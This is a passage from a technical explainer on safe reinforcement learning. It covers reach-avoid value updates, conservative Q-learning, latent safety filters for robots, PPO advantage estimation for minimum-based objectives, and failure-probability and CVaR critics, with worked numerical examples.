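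Against the worst-case disturbance from the grid solution, the learned controller still failed from 10.4% of the states that the best controller could have kept safe. The networks take up 284 KB, compared with 0.7 GB for the grid of 91 million values. This saving matters most for larger systems, which a grid cannot handle, but for those there is also no exact solution to use in measuring how often the controller fails where the best one would succeed.

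### Conservative Q-learning for reach-avoid games

Another way to counter optimistic critics is conservative Q-learning, which adds the value estimates to the loss so that the network lowers them unless the data raise them. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies it to reaching a goal safely against a disturbance, using a DQN-style network that scores every combination of control and disturbance.

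Their method starts from a different reach-avoid update:

V(s) ← min( g(s), max( l(s), γ max min V(s′) ) )

The inner maximum is over the agent's actions and the minimum is over the disturbances. This update is the reach-avoid counterpart of the shorter safety rule that multiplies the next value by γ. Li and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction and that the resulting value is positive exactly when the agent can reach the goal safely, at any γ below 1. In the earlier reach-avoid chain with γ = 0.8, it gives the first state a value of 0.256, which has the correct sign, while the update by Hsu and colleagues gives −0.024.

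In theory, γ needs no schedule, but small values are still hard to distinguish from zero. Even on a two-dimensional problem, the sets that Li and colleagues computed on a grid differed somewhat between discount factors. They attributed this to powers of γ becoming too small. The DQN target printed in their algorithm omits γ, which would remove the contraction, so the update above is the one to implement.

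The loss is the squared error plus λ times the value, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the theoretical analysis, this means subtracting λ from the result of each update. If V is the true value, the conservative value lies between V − λ/(1 − γ) and V − λ. It never exceeds the true value, so every state it labels successful is successful, provided the network fits the conservative value exactly.

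The lower bound is much looser. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.05, the value could be up to 5 too low. The target margin in the main experiment is at most 2, so under this bound the penalty could rule out every state.

That experiment has three carts, each with a position and a speed. The first must reach a target zone while staying at least 2 units from the other two. The disturbance is up to half as strong as the control. For each penalty, Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 starting states that the critic had labelled successful and ran the learned policies for up to 1,000 steps.

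| Penalty λ | Size of the region labelled successful | Success rate inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85.4% |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| 0.05 | 82.5% | 91.3% |

The success rates alone overstate the penalty's benefit. For every 100 states that the critic accepted without a penalty, about 85 succeeded and 15 failed. With the largest penalty, it accepted about 83, of which roughly 75 succeeded and 7 failed. The penalty roughly halved the number of accepted states that failed, but the critic also accepted about ten fewer states that succeeded. This may be a good tradeoff for a critic that decides whether a robot may start a task. The networks also trained for different lengths of time (1,290, 1,650 and 1,470 epochs), so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

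The same update can learn pure safety if the target margin is −1 everywhere. Every safe state then has a value of exactly zero. With larger networks and no penalty, the controller stayed safe for 600 steps from 79.2% of the starting states that the critic had labelled safe. This rate is lower than in the reach-avoid experiment, although the two tests differ in length and in their criteria for success.

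### Safety critics on learned states

In the experiments so far, the critic receives exact positions and speeds. A robot with cameras has images instead, so recent methods first use a neural network called an encoder to compress each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state. The critic's target is the same except that the latent state replaces s. The encoder is often part of a world model, a network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

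The margin may also have to be learned. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a classifier trained on labelled examples of failure supplies the margin. Reinforcement learning then trains the critic and a safety policy inside the world model, so the agent can fail in imagined futures instead of real ones. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that when the set of actions is small and finite, the program can compute the safest one directly from the critic, as DQN does. Otherwise it needs an actor-critic method such as SAC.

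*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* combines SAC with an existing controller, a fixed PPO policy that moves the joints of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The SAC actor chooses only the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, so the critic doesn't have to model the whole body. During training, a simulated laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the margin is this distance minus a safety buffer. The critic can use camera images, laser scans or both.

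Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, add a written safety rule to the latent state. A single SAC critic can then give the same scene different safety values under different rules, such as avoiding contact with one object or another. Some failures, such as spilling a drink, have no obvious distance measure. For these, the researchers propose asking a vision-language model whether an image shows a failure and turning the answer into a fixed positive or negative margin. This gives the critic a sign to learn from but no information about how close a failure is. In simulated tasks, the method reduced violations and transferred partly to rules not used in training.

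The main new risk is that the encoder discards information that matters for safety. An encoder can become good at predicting its own next output while ignoring features that a controller needs, according to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026). If two situations produce the same latent state and only one is safe, no critic can distinguish them. The paper compares three remedies: training a safety classifier on the existing latent state, including safety labels in the world model's training, and adding a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

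In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) report detailed results for a critic of this kind. They trained one SAC safety critic and actor for several two-armed robots, using a frozen encoder. The encoder's output comes from a single moment and does not explicitly include speed, so they added the speed of each part of the arm. The margin is the distance between an obstacle and the robot or anything it is holding. Entropy appears only in the actor's loss, and α falls from 0.2 to 0.02 over the first 20,000 updates.

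Because SAC is off-policy, training could start from several hundred recordings of an ordinary motion planner, including collisions. The robots then collected new episodes. In 80% of them, the safety critic could override the planner. In the other 20%, the planner ran alone with random disturbances, which kept adding new failures to the buffer.

The tests covered five robots and five tasks. Each model trained on four robots and was then tested on all five.

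| | Planner alone | With critic, robots seen in training | With critic, unseen robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |
| Tasks completed | 32.2% | 23.7% | 29.4% |

The researchers always placed the obstacle in the planner's path, and the planner did not know about it, so the first column is a deliberately hard starting point. The critic clearly helped, but many collisions remained and fewer tasks were completed. The results also varied between robots. When Piper was the unseen robot, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. The average collision rate on unseen robots was 49.7% with or without the added speed information.

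The discount factor may explain some of the remaining collisions. Tabbara and colleagues used γ = 0.9 and 25 decisions per second, which gives an effective horizon of 0.4 seconds. At this γ, a steady margin of 1 followed by a failure margin of −0.2 turns the value negative only one step before the failure. A real arm gets more warning, because its margin shrinks as it approaches an obstacle, and it can also stop quickly. But the published settings list a single fixed γ, so repeating the experiment while raising γ in stages would be a simple way to test this explanation.

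## Adapting PPO

DQN and SAC apply the new update to one stored step at a time, while PPO uses longer stretches of a rollout. PPO estimates an action's advantage by looking one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and then averages the estimates. When the objective is a sum, a shortcut computes this average in one fast pass over the data. The shortcut gives the wrong result when the objective is a minimum, so PPO needs a new advantage calculation as well as a new critic target.

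### The shortcut for sums

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from the k-step advantage, which uses k observed rewards and then the critic:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀)

Short estimates depend heavily on the critic and carry over its errors, while long ones depend on many random actions and so vary more between rollouts. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between them. The one-step estimate gets a weight of 1 − λ, and each extra step multiplies the weight by λ. With λ = 0.95, the weights are 5%, 4.75%, about 4.5% and so on.

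The shortcut works because most of the critic's values cancel. The one-step advantage is δ₀ = r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀). Adding γδ₁ gives the two-step advantage, since γV(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every longer estimate is also a discounted sum of δ terms, and the weighted average of all of them reduces to:

A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The code starts at the end of the rollout and works back. Each advantage is the current δ plus γλ times the next advantage.

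In the earlier delivery example, going through the doorway had a δ of 0.6, and the critic valued the storeroom at 4. If the robot then delivers the parcel for a reward of 5, the second δ is 5 − 4 = 1. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95, the advantage of using the doorway is 0.6 + (0.9 × 0.95) × 1 = 1.455. Weighting the one-step estimate of 0.6 by 5% and the two-step estimate of 1.5 by 95% gives the same number. The two-step estimate gets all the remaining weight because the episode ends with the delivery.

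### Why a minimum needs every length

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* introduced RC-PPO, a version of PPO for reaching a goal safely at low cost. It builds its estimates from this function:

φ(x, y) = (1 − γ)x + γ min(x, y)

In φ(x, y), x is the current margin and y is the value from the next state onward. The one-step estimate of the value of s₀ is φ(g₀, V(s₁)), the two-step estimate is φ(g₀, φ(g₁, V(s₂))), and so on. Subtracting V(s₀) from each estimate gives an advantage.

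The paper uses negative numbers for success, so the minimum is the agent's closest approach to the goal, and the actor tries to lower the value. If positive numbers mean safe, the same function gives the discounted safety value, and the actor tries to raise it. If the task is to reach a goal and positive numbers mean success, the function uses a maximum instead of a minimum.

Suppose a drone records margins of 1.0 and 0.5, and the critic values the three states along the way at 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2. With γ = 0.9:

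- The one-step estimate is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so the one-step advantage is 0.46 − 0.3 = 0.16.
- For the two-step estimate, the second state is worth 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.13. The first is then worth 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × (−0.13) = −0.017, and the two-step advantage is −0.317.

If the rollout stops there and λ = 0.95, the average is 0.05 × 0.16 + 0.95 × (−0.317) = −0.293. The action looked good one step ahead, but the next step brought the drone close to danger, so PPO makes the action less likely.

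The old shortcut also gives −0.293 here. Both minimums selected the value of what follows, so φ behaved like an ordinary weighted sum. The methods disagree once a current margin is the lower number, as it is when the first margin is 0.2:

| | First margin 1.0 | First margin 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step advantage | 0.160 | −0.100 |
| Two-step advantage | −0.317 | −0.397 |
| Average of the two advantages | −0.293 | −0.382 |
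| Averaging the futures first, then applying φ | −0.293 | −0.373 |
| Old shortcut, δ₀ + γλδ₁ | −0.293 | −0.553 |

The old shortcut fails because its terms no longer cancel. In the second column, the margin of 0.2 replaces the critic's 0.4 in the first δ, but the second δ still subtracts 0.4. The shortcut can also give an action credit for events that could not affect its score. If the drone is already at its worst moment, a better-than-expected outcome later raises the shortcut's advantage even though it cannot raise the minimum.

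The method in the fourth row averages the short and long estimates of the future at each step and then applies φ. It too needs just one pass, but its error can only make an action look safer than the correct average does, as with the earlier averaging error in random environments.

The reliable method is to compute each length separately:

1. Run the actor and record the margin g and the critic's value V for every state.
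2. Let R₀(t) be V(sₜ), or the final margin if the episode really ended at sₜ.
3. Work back through the rollout, setting Rₖ(t) = φ( g(sₜ), Rₖ₋₁(t+1) ) for every available length k.
4. Average R₁(t), R₂(t) and so on with the λ weights, giving the longest one all the remaining weight.
5. Subtract V(sₜ) to get the advantage. The average before subtraction can serve as the critic's training target.

PPO's clipped actor objective stays the same. A 400-step rollout needs 80,200 evaluations of φ instead of 400, but each takes only a few arithmetic operations. With λ = 0.95, estimates longer than 100 steps together have about 0.6% of the weight, so the code can omit them with little effect.

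The averaging formula printed in the RC-PPO paper multiplies the k-step advantage by λᵏ/(1 − λ) instead of the standard (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. With λ = 0.95, this makes every weight 380 times too large. The common practice of rescaling advantages within each batch would cancel this factor in the actor's update, but a critic target built from these advantages would be badly wrong.

The advantage also depends on how the code handles the end of a rollout. If the code cuts the weights off after two steps and rescales them to add up to 1, the two estimates in the first example get weights of 51% and 49%. The advantage is then −0.072 instead of −0.293, so most of the warning is lost.

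### Which steps count towards the gradient

PPO improves its actor by following an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction of change in the actor's parameters that raises the value fastest. For a sum, the policy gradient theorem says that this direction is proportional to the average of

Q(s,a) × the gradient of log π(a|s)

over the states and actions that the policy produces. Replacing Q(s,a) with the advantage leaves the average unchanged and makes it less noisy.

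The proof differentiates Q(s,a). When the objective is a sum, a change in the actor's later behaviour always affects Q through the next state's value. With an undiscounted minimum, Q(s,a) = min( g(s), V(s′) ), so when the current margin g(s) is lower than V(s′), it determines Q and small changes in later actions have no effect.

The formula for the gradient therefore looks the same but covers fewer states. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced a forerunner of RC-PPO, counts a step only if the future, rather than the current margin, has determined the value at every step so far. RC-PPO expresses this with an absorbing state, an imaginary final state that the trajectory enters as soon as the current margin determines the value, so later steps do not count.

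Suppose a drone passes a tree with a margin of 0.2 and then flies into open space, where it can keep a margin of 5. Only the actions that brought it close to the tree count towards the gradient for its starting state, because its actions in open space cannot change the margin of 0.2.

The transition rule printed for RC-PPO compares the current value with the next margin, but the proof compares the current margin with the next value, which is the comparison that follows from the minimum. Simulations of the absorbing state should use the proof's version.

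RC-PPO samples from the original dynamics and trains on the whole rollout, even past the point where a trajectory should stop, because that point depends on a critic that changes throughout training. Its update is therefore no longer the exact gradient for the starting state. The extra steps are still useful because each one improves the actor's behaviour from that step onward, and the drone may later start in open space. However, training on them may make a network with limited capacity behave better in open space but worse near the tree.

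The actor's randomness causes another approximation. During training, V(s) averages min( g(s), V(s′) ) over the actor's possible actions, and V(s′) is itself an average of the same kind. V(s) can therefore exceed the policy's average worst moment, as in the earlier examples with random transitions. To correct this, RC-PPO and its forerunner fix the policy after training to the actor's most likely action in each state, then retrain the critic on that policy. In a deterministic simulator, every state then has only one future, so the averaging error disappears.

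A simpler actor-critic version of RC-PPO, with finitely many states and one-step estimates, provably converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof does not apply to the multi-step averages used in the experiments.

### RC-PPO's discount condition

RC-PPO uses the sign of its value to find the smallest cost budget with which the agent can still reach the goal, so a wrong sign leads to a wrong budget. The paper gives a condition under which discounting cannot hide a reachable goal. Suppose that the target margin is never worse than −G_max, that it is above ε at the goal, and that the agent arrives within T steps. With positive numbers meaning success, the worst case is a margin of −G_max at every step until arrival. The value at the start is then at least

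−(1 − γᵀ)G_max + γᵀε

which is positive if

γᵀ/(1 − γᵀ) > G_max/ε

The printed proof omits the minus sign in front of ε, but the condition is correct. The condition also applies to safety values if G_max is the largest safety margin and ε is the depth of the failure. With a steady margin of 1 and a failure margin of −0.2, it gives 18 steps of warning at γ = 0.99, the same as the earlier calculation.

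For T = 200, the choice of γ makes a large difference:

| γ | γ²⁰⁰ | γ²⁰⁰/(1 − γ²⁰⁰) | Goal margin needed if G_max = 1 | Largest G_max if the goal margin is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.134 | 0.155 | 6.5 | 46 |
| 0.999 | 0.819 | 4.51 | 0.22 | 1,354 |

An ordinary distance-based margin is close to zero at the edge of the goal, so ε is tiny and no practical γ meets the condition. The PPO adaptation therefore sets the margin to −300 everywhere inside the goal (+300 if positive numbers mean success). This creates a gap between reaching the goal and nearly reaching it, without moving the goal's boundary. The size of the value no longer measures how far inside the goal the agent gets, but the method needs only the sign.

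The gap is too small to guarantee the sign in the paper's own experiments, which used γ = 0.99. Margins outside the goal reach about 987 in the pendulum task, but the limit for a 200-step episode is 46. With margins that large, the guarantee covers only arrivals within 26 steps.

A second problem is that RC-PPO's full margin is the worst of the target margin, a flag for past failures and the unspent cost budget. The flag contributes at most C, which RC-PPO sets to the size of the worst target margin. A goal margin of 300 therefore can't raise ε above C. Since G_max is at least C, the right-hand side of the condition is never below 1. The condition then requires γᵀ to be above one half, which limits T to 68 steps at γ = 0.99 and 692 at γ = 0.999. An agent that arrives with almost no budget left has an even smaller margin.

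RC-PPO can still work well when the condition fails, because a real agent's margin usually improves as it approaches the goal. In the paper's benchmarks, RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as the best alternatives. But a new task with long episodes needs a higher γ, and enlarging the goal margin alone does not reliably replace this.

### Two requirements at once

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, extend this approach to tasks with two requirements. Their algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. It covers two objectives:

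| Objective | Formula | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-always-avoid | min( max over t of l(sₜ), min over t of g(sₜ) ) | Reach the goal and never fail, before or after arriving |
| Reach-reach | min( max over t of l₁(sₜ), max over t of l₂(sₜ) ) | Reach two goals in either order |

The first, reach-always-avoid, also accounts for what happens after arrival, which the reach-avoid objective ignores. The drone in the earlier example, which entered the no-fly zone just after landing, scores 2 under reach-avoid but −1 under reach-always-avoid.

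*Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) shows why this matters with a simulated drug treatment. The patient's total exposure to the drug must reach a therapeutic level, while the concentration in the kidneys must stay below a toxic one. A reach-avoid controller raised the level in the blood quickly and met the first requirement, but the drug then moved into the kidneys and exceeded the toxic limit there. Stopping the infusion as soon as the patient had received enough did not prevent this. The reach-always-avoid controller met both requirements.

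As with reach-avoid, learning a value for each requirement and taking the lower one is not enough, because the lower value is only an upper bound on the true one. In an example from Sharpless and colleagues, a boat upstream of two islands in a strong current can reach either island but not both.

Their decomposition theorems solve this by changing the target margin. For reach-always-avoid, the new target margin is

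l̃(s) = min( l(s), V_A(s) )

where V_A is the ordinary safety value. Arriving somewhere now counts only as much as the agent's ability to stay safe from there. Solving a standard reach-avoid problem with l̃ in place of l gives exactly the reach-always-avoid value.

Suppose a drone can land on either of two pads and has a large safety margin on the way to both. The first pad has a target margin of 2, but the wind there will push the drone into the no-fly zone, so V_A = −1. The second has a target margin of 1 and V_A = 1.5. Under reach-avoid, the pads score 2 and 1, so the drone chooses the first. With the new margins, they score −1 and 1, so it chooses the second.

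For reach-reach, let V₁ and V₂ be the values of reaching each goal alone. The new target margin is

l̃(s) = max( min( l₁(s), V₂(s) ), min( l₂(s), V₁(s) ) )

Each state gets a margin that is high if the agent is at one goal and can still reach the other. Solving a plain reaching problem with this margin gives the reach-reach value.

The best policy for these tasks may need memory. If a robot is between two goals, the right direction depends on which one it has already visited. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add two numbers to the state. For reach-always-avoid, these are the best target margin and the worst safety margin so far. They prove that no further information about the past can improve the result. In the proof, the agent follows the reach-avoid policy until continuing would lower the outcome it has already secured, then switches to the pure safety policy.

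### Training the parts together

DOHJ-PPO adds an actor and a critic for each simpler problem in the decomposition. Reach-always-avoid needs one extra pair, for safety, and reach-reach needs two, one for each goal. The main actor and critic learn alongside the extra ones, using the extra critics' current estimates to compute l̃. All of them use advantage estimates built with φ or its counterparts for reaching and reach-avoid.

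For reach-avoid, the counterpart of φ is

(1 − γ)min(l, g) + γ min( g, max(l, y) )

where y is the value of what follows. The paper's formula for the k-step advantage then subtracts the critic's value at the end of the stretch, where it should subtract the value at the start. It also repeats RC-PPO's λ factor. In its policy-gradient proof, the inequalities that determine when later actions matter are reversed. They matter when the next state's value is above the current target margin and below the current safety margin.

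PPO learns only from recent rollouts, which causes a problem when the parts are trained together. A safety actor that trains alone may settle in a safe region far from the goal, and its critic would then be inaccurate near the goal, where the main actor needs it. DOHJ-PPO avoids this with coupled resets, which start the extra actors' episodes from states that the main actor has visited. Without coupled resets, DOHJ-PPO did no better than standard baselines such as constrained PPO (CPPO), which maximises a reward subject to a limit on a cost.

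Sharpless and colleagues tested both objectives in four simulated environments: a hopping robot, an F-16 fighter jet, a point robot among obstacles and HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. In one task, the jet had to fly through a gate and then turn before hitting a wall. In another, HalfCheetah had to run to a target on one side and then to one on the other. The discount factor rose during training from 0.995 to 0.999 or 0.9995, depending on the environment.

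Each test used 1,000 trajectories from new random starting positions. DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate in all eight tasks. None of the ten baselines did well on both objectives, though most of them often met one. DOHJ-PPO's lead grew as the dynamics became more complex, and it generally completed the tasks in the fewest steps.

Some of this advantage comes from the choice of baselines. RC-PPO and the original reach-avoid method were not designed for either dual objective, so their failures reflect the objective more than the quality of the algorithms. The constrained baselines are a fairer test, but their results depend on how the researchers translate the task into a reward and a constraint. For reach-reach, Sharpless and colleagues tried three versions of CPPO. The version closest to the true objective did worst, and a cruder one that added the two goals did far better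 than the others.

### What remains unproved when the dynamics are random

The decomposition theorems assume that each action always leads to the same next state, but DOHJ-PPO's critics average over actions inside the update. Sharpless and colleagues prove that this is sound when only the policy is random. For reach-avoid at a fixed discount, the critic's value for a random policy never exceeds the best achievable value, and a policy that chooses only the best actions attains it. Maximising the averaged value therefore gives an optimal policy.

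No such result covers random transitions, where the earlier averaging error also affects l̃. Suppose that after landing on a pad, a drone keeps a margin of 3 half the time and drifts to −1 the other half, so the average safety value is 1. If the pad's target margin is also 1, then l̃ = 1 and the pad looks safe, although half the landings end in failure.

To see how much this matters in practice, Sharpless and colleagues added random noise to HalfCheetah's velocities and compared DOHJ-PPO with the three best baselines for each objective. They tested noise with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, as well as a version without noise. In reach-always-avoid, DOHJ-PPO's peak success rate was 8% to 22% above the next best method's, except at the highest noise level, where all the methods did equally badly. In reach-reach, it led by more than 30% in three of the four settings and by more than 15%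 in the other. The test covers only one robot, and the curves show the best of three training runs for each method, so they indicate what each method can achieve rather than how it usually performs.

RC-PPO has the same theoretical limit. Its theory assumes deterministic dynamics, which rules out domain randomisation.

Hirsch and colleagues prove that both decompositions remain exact in continuous time, with a fixed deadline, against an adversary that chooses the worst disturbance at each moment. The guarantee covers the worst case under bounded disturbances, not average outcomes. It does not extend to every decomposition. Without an adversary, the reach-reach value equals the better of two plans, "first goal 1, then goal 2" and the reverse. An adversary may be able to control the order in which the agent reaches the goals but unable to keep it from reaching either one. Both fixed plans then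 fail, even though the agent can still reach both goals.

The proofs also assume exact values. Hirsch and colleagues warn that errors in learned values could make an agent switch between its policies at the wrong time. For example, a drone that overestimates its safety value might switch too late to recover. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Fan et al., 2026) addresses this timing problem by defining values over the history of states, not just the current state, which gives optimal policies for a broader class of multi-part tasks.

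When the dynamics are random, an engineer can instead train on the probability of success. Pan and colleagues average over next states inside a reach-avoid update and show that the update's unique solution certifies a probability of reaching the goal safely. Discounting shrinks this value when the goal is far away, even if success is likely, so they add a correction factor based on how long successful runs take.

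With the additive rewards of Hoshino and Nakahira, PPO does not need the new update and can use its ordinary one-pass advantage calculation. However, the critic no longer measures how large the safety margin is.

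## Training against rare bad outcomes

In a random environment, the same policy can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a delivery route returns 10 with probability 90% and −50 with probability 10%. The mean return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so an agent that maximises the mean chooses this route over one that always returns 3.

An engineer who calls the first route too risky could mean three things. The first is its probability of ever failing, which is 10%. The second is the severity of its worst outcomes, which engineers usually measure with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in a stated worst percentage of cases, such as the worst 10%. Those cases all return −50, so the 10% CVaR is −50. Half of the worst 20% return −50 and half return 10, so the 20% CVaR is −20. The third is the lowest return that an opponent could force using disturbances within stated limits. ISAACS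 trains against such an opponent.

The table shows how the measures change when the bad outcome becomes worse or rarer. The other outcome is always 10, and the values in the last column hold if a disturbance can cause the bad outcome.

| Bad outcome | Probability of failure | Mean | 10% CVaR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50, 10% of the time | 10% | 4 | −50 | −50 |
| −500, 10% of the time | 10% | −41 | −500 | −500 |
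| −50, 1% of the time | 1% | 9.4 | 4 | −50 |

CVaR depends on both the probability and the severity of bad outcomes, while the probability of failure leaves out severity and the worst case leaves out probability. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) presents a single training framework that accepts limits on the mean, the CVaR, the variance or the probability of reaching bad states, so the engineer can choose the measure separately from the algorithm.

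For costs, the worst outcomes are the highest ones. A limit on the 10% CVaR of a cost also keeps the probability of exceeding that limit to at most 10%. Some papers label the same CVaR by the fraction left out, so their "0.9" means the worst 10%.

### The probability of ever failing

A critic can learn the probability of failure from a signal f(s) that is 1 in a failed state and 0 elsewhere. Let P(s,a) be the probability that the agent fails now or later if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In a failed state, P is 1. In any other state, a failure can only come later, so P is the average failure probability at the next step. One formula covers both cases:

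P(s,a) = f(s) + (1 − f(s)) × the expected value of P(s′,a′)

The factor 1 − f(s) stops the count at the first failure. Without it, the formula would count every step spent in a failed state, and the total could exceed 1. Random transitions cause no averaging error, as with the success-probability critic of Fontanari and colleagues.

Multiplying the expected value of the next state by γ makes the update a contraction but lowers the estimated probability of failure. Suppose a robot has a 0.05% chance of falling at each step. With γ = 0.99, the critic's exact value is about 0.047, which satisfies a limit of 5% even though the robot falls in 39% of 1,000-step episodes.

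Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use this discounted critic in a method called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The agent first learns an easier task where failures are acceptable, such as in simulation, and then a harder task where they are not. SAC trains the policy in both phases. Whenever the agent acts under the critic's control, it follows these steps:

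1. Sample several candidate actions from the actor.
2. Discard those with a predicted failure probability above a threshold ε.
3. Choose among the rest according to the actor's probabilities. If none remain, take the action with the lowest predicted probability of failure.

The safety critic trains on a small buffer of recent episodes because SAC's full replay buffer includes reckless behaviour from early in training. Those older episodes would make even a careful action look dangerous because of what the old policy did next. During the first phase, the agent prefers actions just below the threshold, which provide the most information about where the boundary lies.

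Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments. In the first, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits. It fell into a pit about 1% of the time while learning the final task. With ε = 0.05 it took the long way around, and with ε = 0.2 it crossed the narrow bridge between the pits. In the second, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to walk at 0.4. During this training it fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with plain SAC. In the third, a robotic hand had to rotate a cube. It dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method tested, but rotated it better with plain SAC.

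Srinivasan and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that the discounted failure probability stays below ε throughout the second phase. The critic must be exact, and its training data must cover every state and action in the new task. Any action that can cause a failure must do so with a probability above ε. With ε = 0.05, this rules out tasks where an action causes a fall 1% of the time, though a safety critic should catch such rare failures. There must also be a safe action in every state where failure has not yet occurred, which is not true for a drone already moving too fast to stop.

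The main advantage of a 0/1 signal is that the engineer only has to detect failures, such as a fall or a dropped cube. But the signal is the same whether the agent barely avoids failure or stays far from it, so the critic learns nothing about danger until the agent fails. A signed margin provides information at every step, but someone has to design it, and its average isn't a probability.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, give another reason to use a margin. They first considered a sparse reward for returning to a known safe region. Neural networks are continuous functions, so a critic trained on this reward tends to extend high values from recoverable states to nearby states where failure is already certain. They therefore added critics trained on a continuous margin. One policy explores, and a separate safety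 policy takes over when these critics predict danger. In simulations of a balancing pole and a drone, both of which fail without control, the method greatly reduced failures compared with ordinary exploration.

### Predicting the whole range of returns

An ordinary critic cannot estimate CVaR because it outputs only the mean. A distributional critic outputs several numbers that together describe the range of possible returns. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017), these numbers are quantiles. The 15% quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below 15% of the time.

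With ten outputs, the critic estimates the 5%, 15% and so on up to the 95% quantile. For the delivery route, the lowest output is −50 and the other nine are 10. Averaging all ten gives the mean, 4. The lowest output gives the 10% CVaR, and the average of the lowest two gives the 20% CVaR.

Each output has its own loss function. Let τ be the fraction that an output should estimate, and let u be the training target minus the output. The quantile loss is

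τu if u is positive, and (1 − τ)|u| if u is negative

For the 5% output, the loss weights overestimates 19 times as heavily as underestimates, so training lowers the output until only about 5% of the targets are below it. Dabney and colleagues give the correct formula but swap the two weights in the sentence that introduces it. Their preferred version, the quantile Huber loss, squares errors near zero to make the gradient smoother.

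The Bellman update works as before, except that each of the next state's N outputs, θⱼ, gives a separate target, r + γθⱼ(s′,a′). The loss compares every current output with every target. Dabney and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy the update is still a contraction when distance is measured as the largest gap between matching quantiles.

The number of outputs limits how rare an outcome the critic can represent. If the −50 occurs 1% of the time, a critic with ten outputs returns 10 for all of them and estimates the 10% CVaR as 10 instead of the correct 4. With 200 outputs, the number Dabney and colleagues used, the lowest two are −50, and the average of the lowest 20 is (2 × (−50) + 18 × 10)/20 = 4.

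A distributional critic can also fix the averaging error in worst-moment objectives. In the earlier example with margins of 1, then 3, then either 3 or −1, an ordinary critic values the first state at 1 instead of 0. A distributional critic stores 3 and −1 separately for the second state. Taking the minimum of each value and the first state's margin of 1 gives 1 and −1, which average to the correct value of 0. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues train their margin critics in this way. Each output has its own target, of the same form as the ISAACS target without the adversary.

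### Tail averages in DQN, SAC and PPO

**DQN** needs N outputs per action instead of one, and the quantile loss instead of its usual loss. Dabney and colleagues also changed the optimiser. On 57 Atari games, the median score rose from 79% of a human player's score to 211%. Their agent still chose the action with the highest mean return, so this gain did not come from avoiding risk.

A risk-averse DQN chooses the action with the highest tail average, both when acting and when computing targets. With the 10% CVaR, it chooses the route that always returns 3. The paper's pseudocode uses the current state to select the target's action, but the equation correctly uses the next state.

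**SAC** needs a critic that takes a state and an action and returns N quantiles. The actor's loss then uses the tail average instead of the critics' minimum, which moves the actor towards actions whose bad outcomes are less severe. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) pools the quantiles from several such critics and drops the highest ones to counter overestimation. This works for returns, but dropping the highest quantiles for costs would remove the worst cases. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use truncation only for their reward critics.

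**PPO** needs a critic that returns N quantiles for a state. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, replace V in the advantage calculation with the tail average V_tail:

δ = r + γV_tail(s′) − V_tail(s)

The rest of the actor's update stays the same. To train the critic, the program starts with the critic's outputs for the last state of the rollout and works backward, multiplying them by γ and adding the reward at each step.

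This method penalises only part of the risk, because PPO averages δ over the possible next states. Suppose both delivery routes end after one step. The average of δ is 4 − V_tail(s) for the risky route and 3 − V_tail(s) for the safe one, so PPO learns the risky route even though its 10% CVaR is −50. The tail average matters only in states where the outcome is still uncertain. Longer advantage estimates weaken the effect further, because the intermediate values of V_tail cancel.

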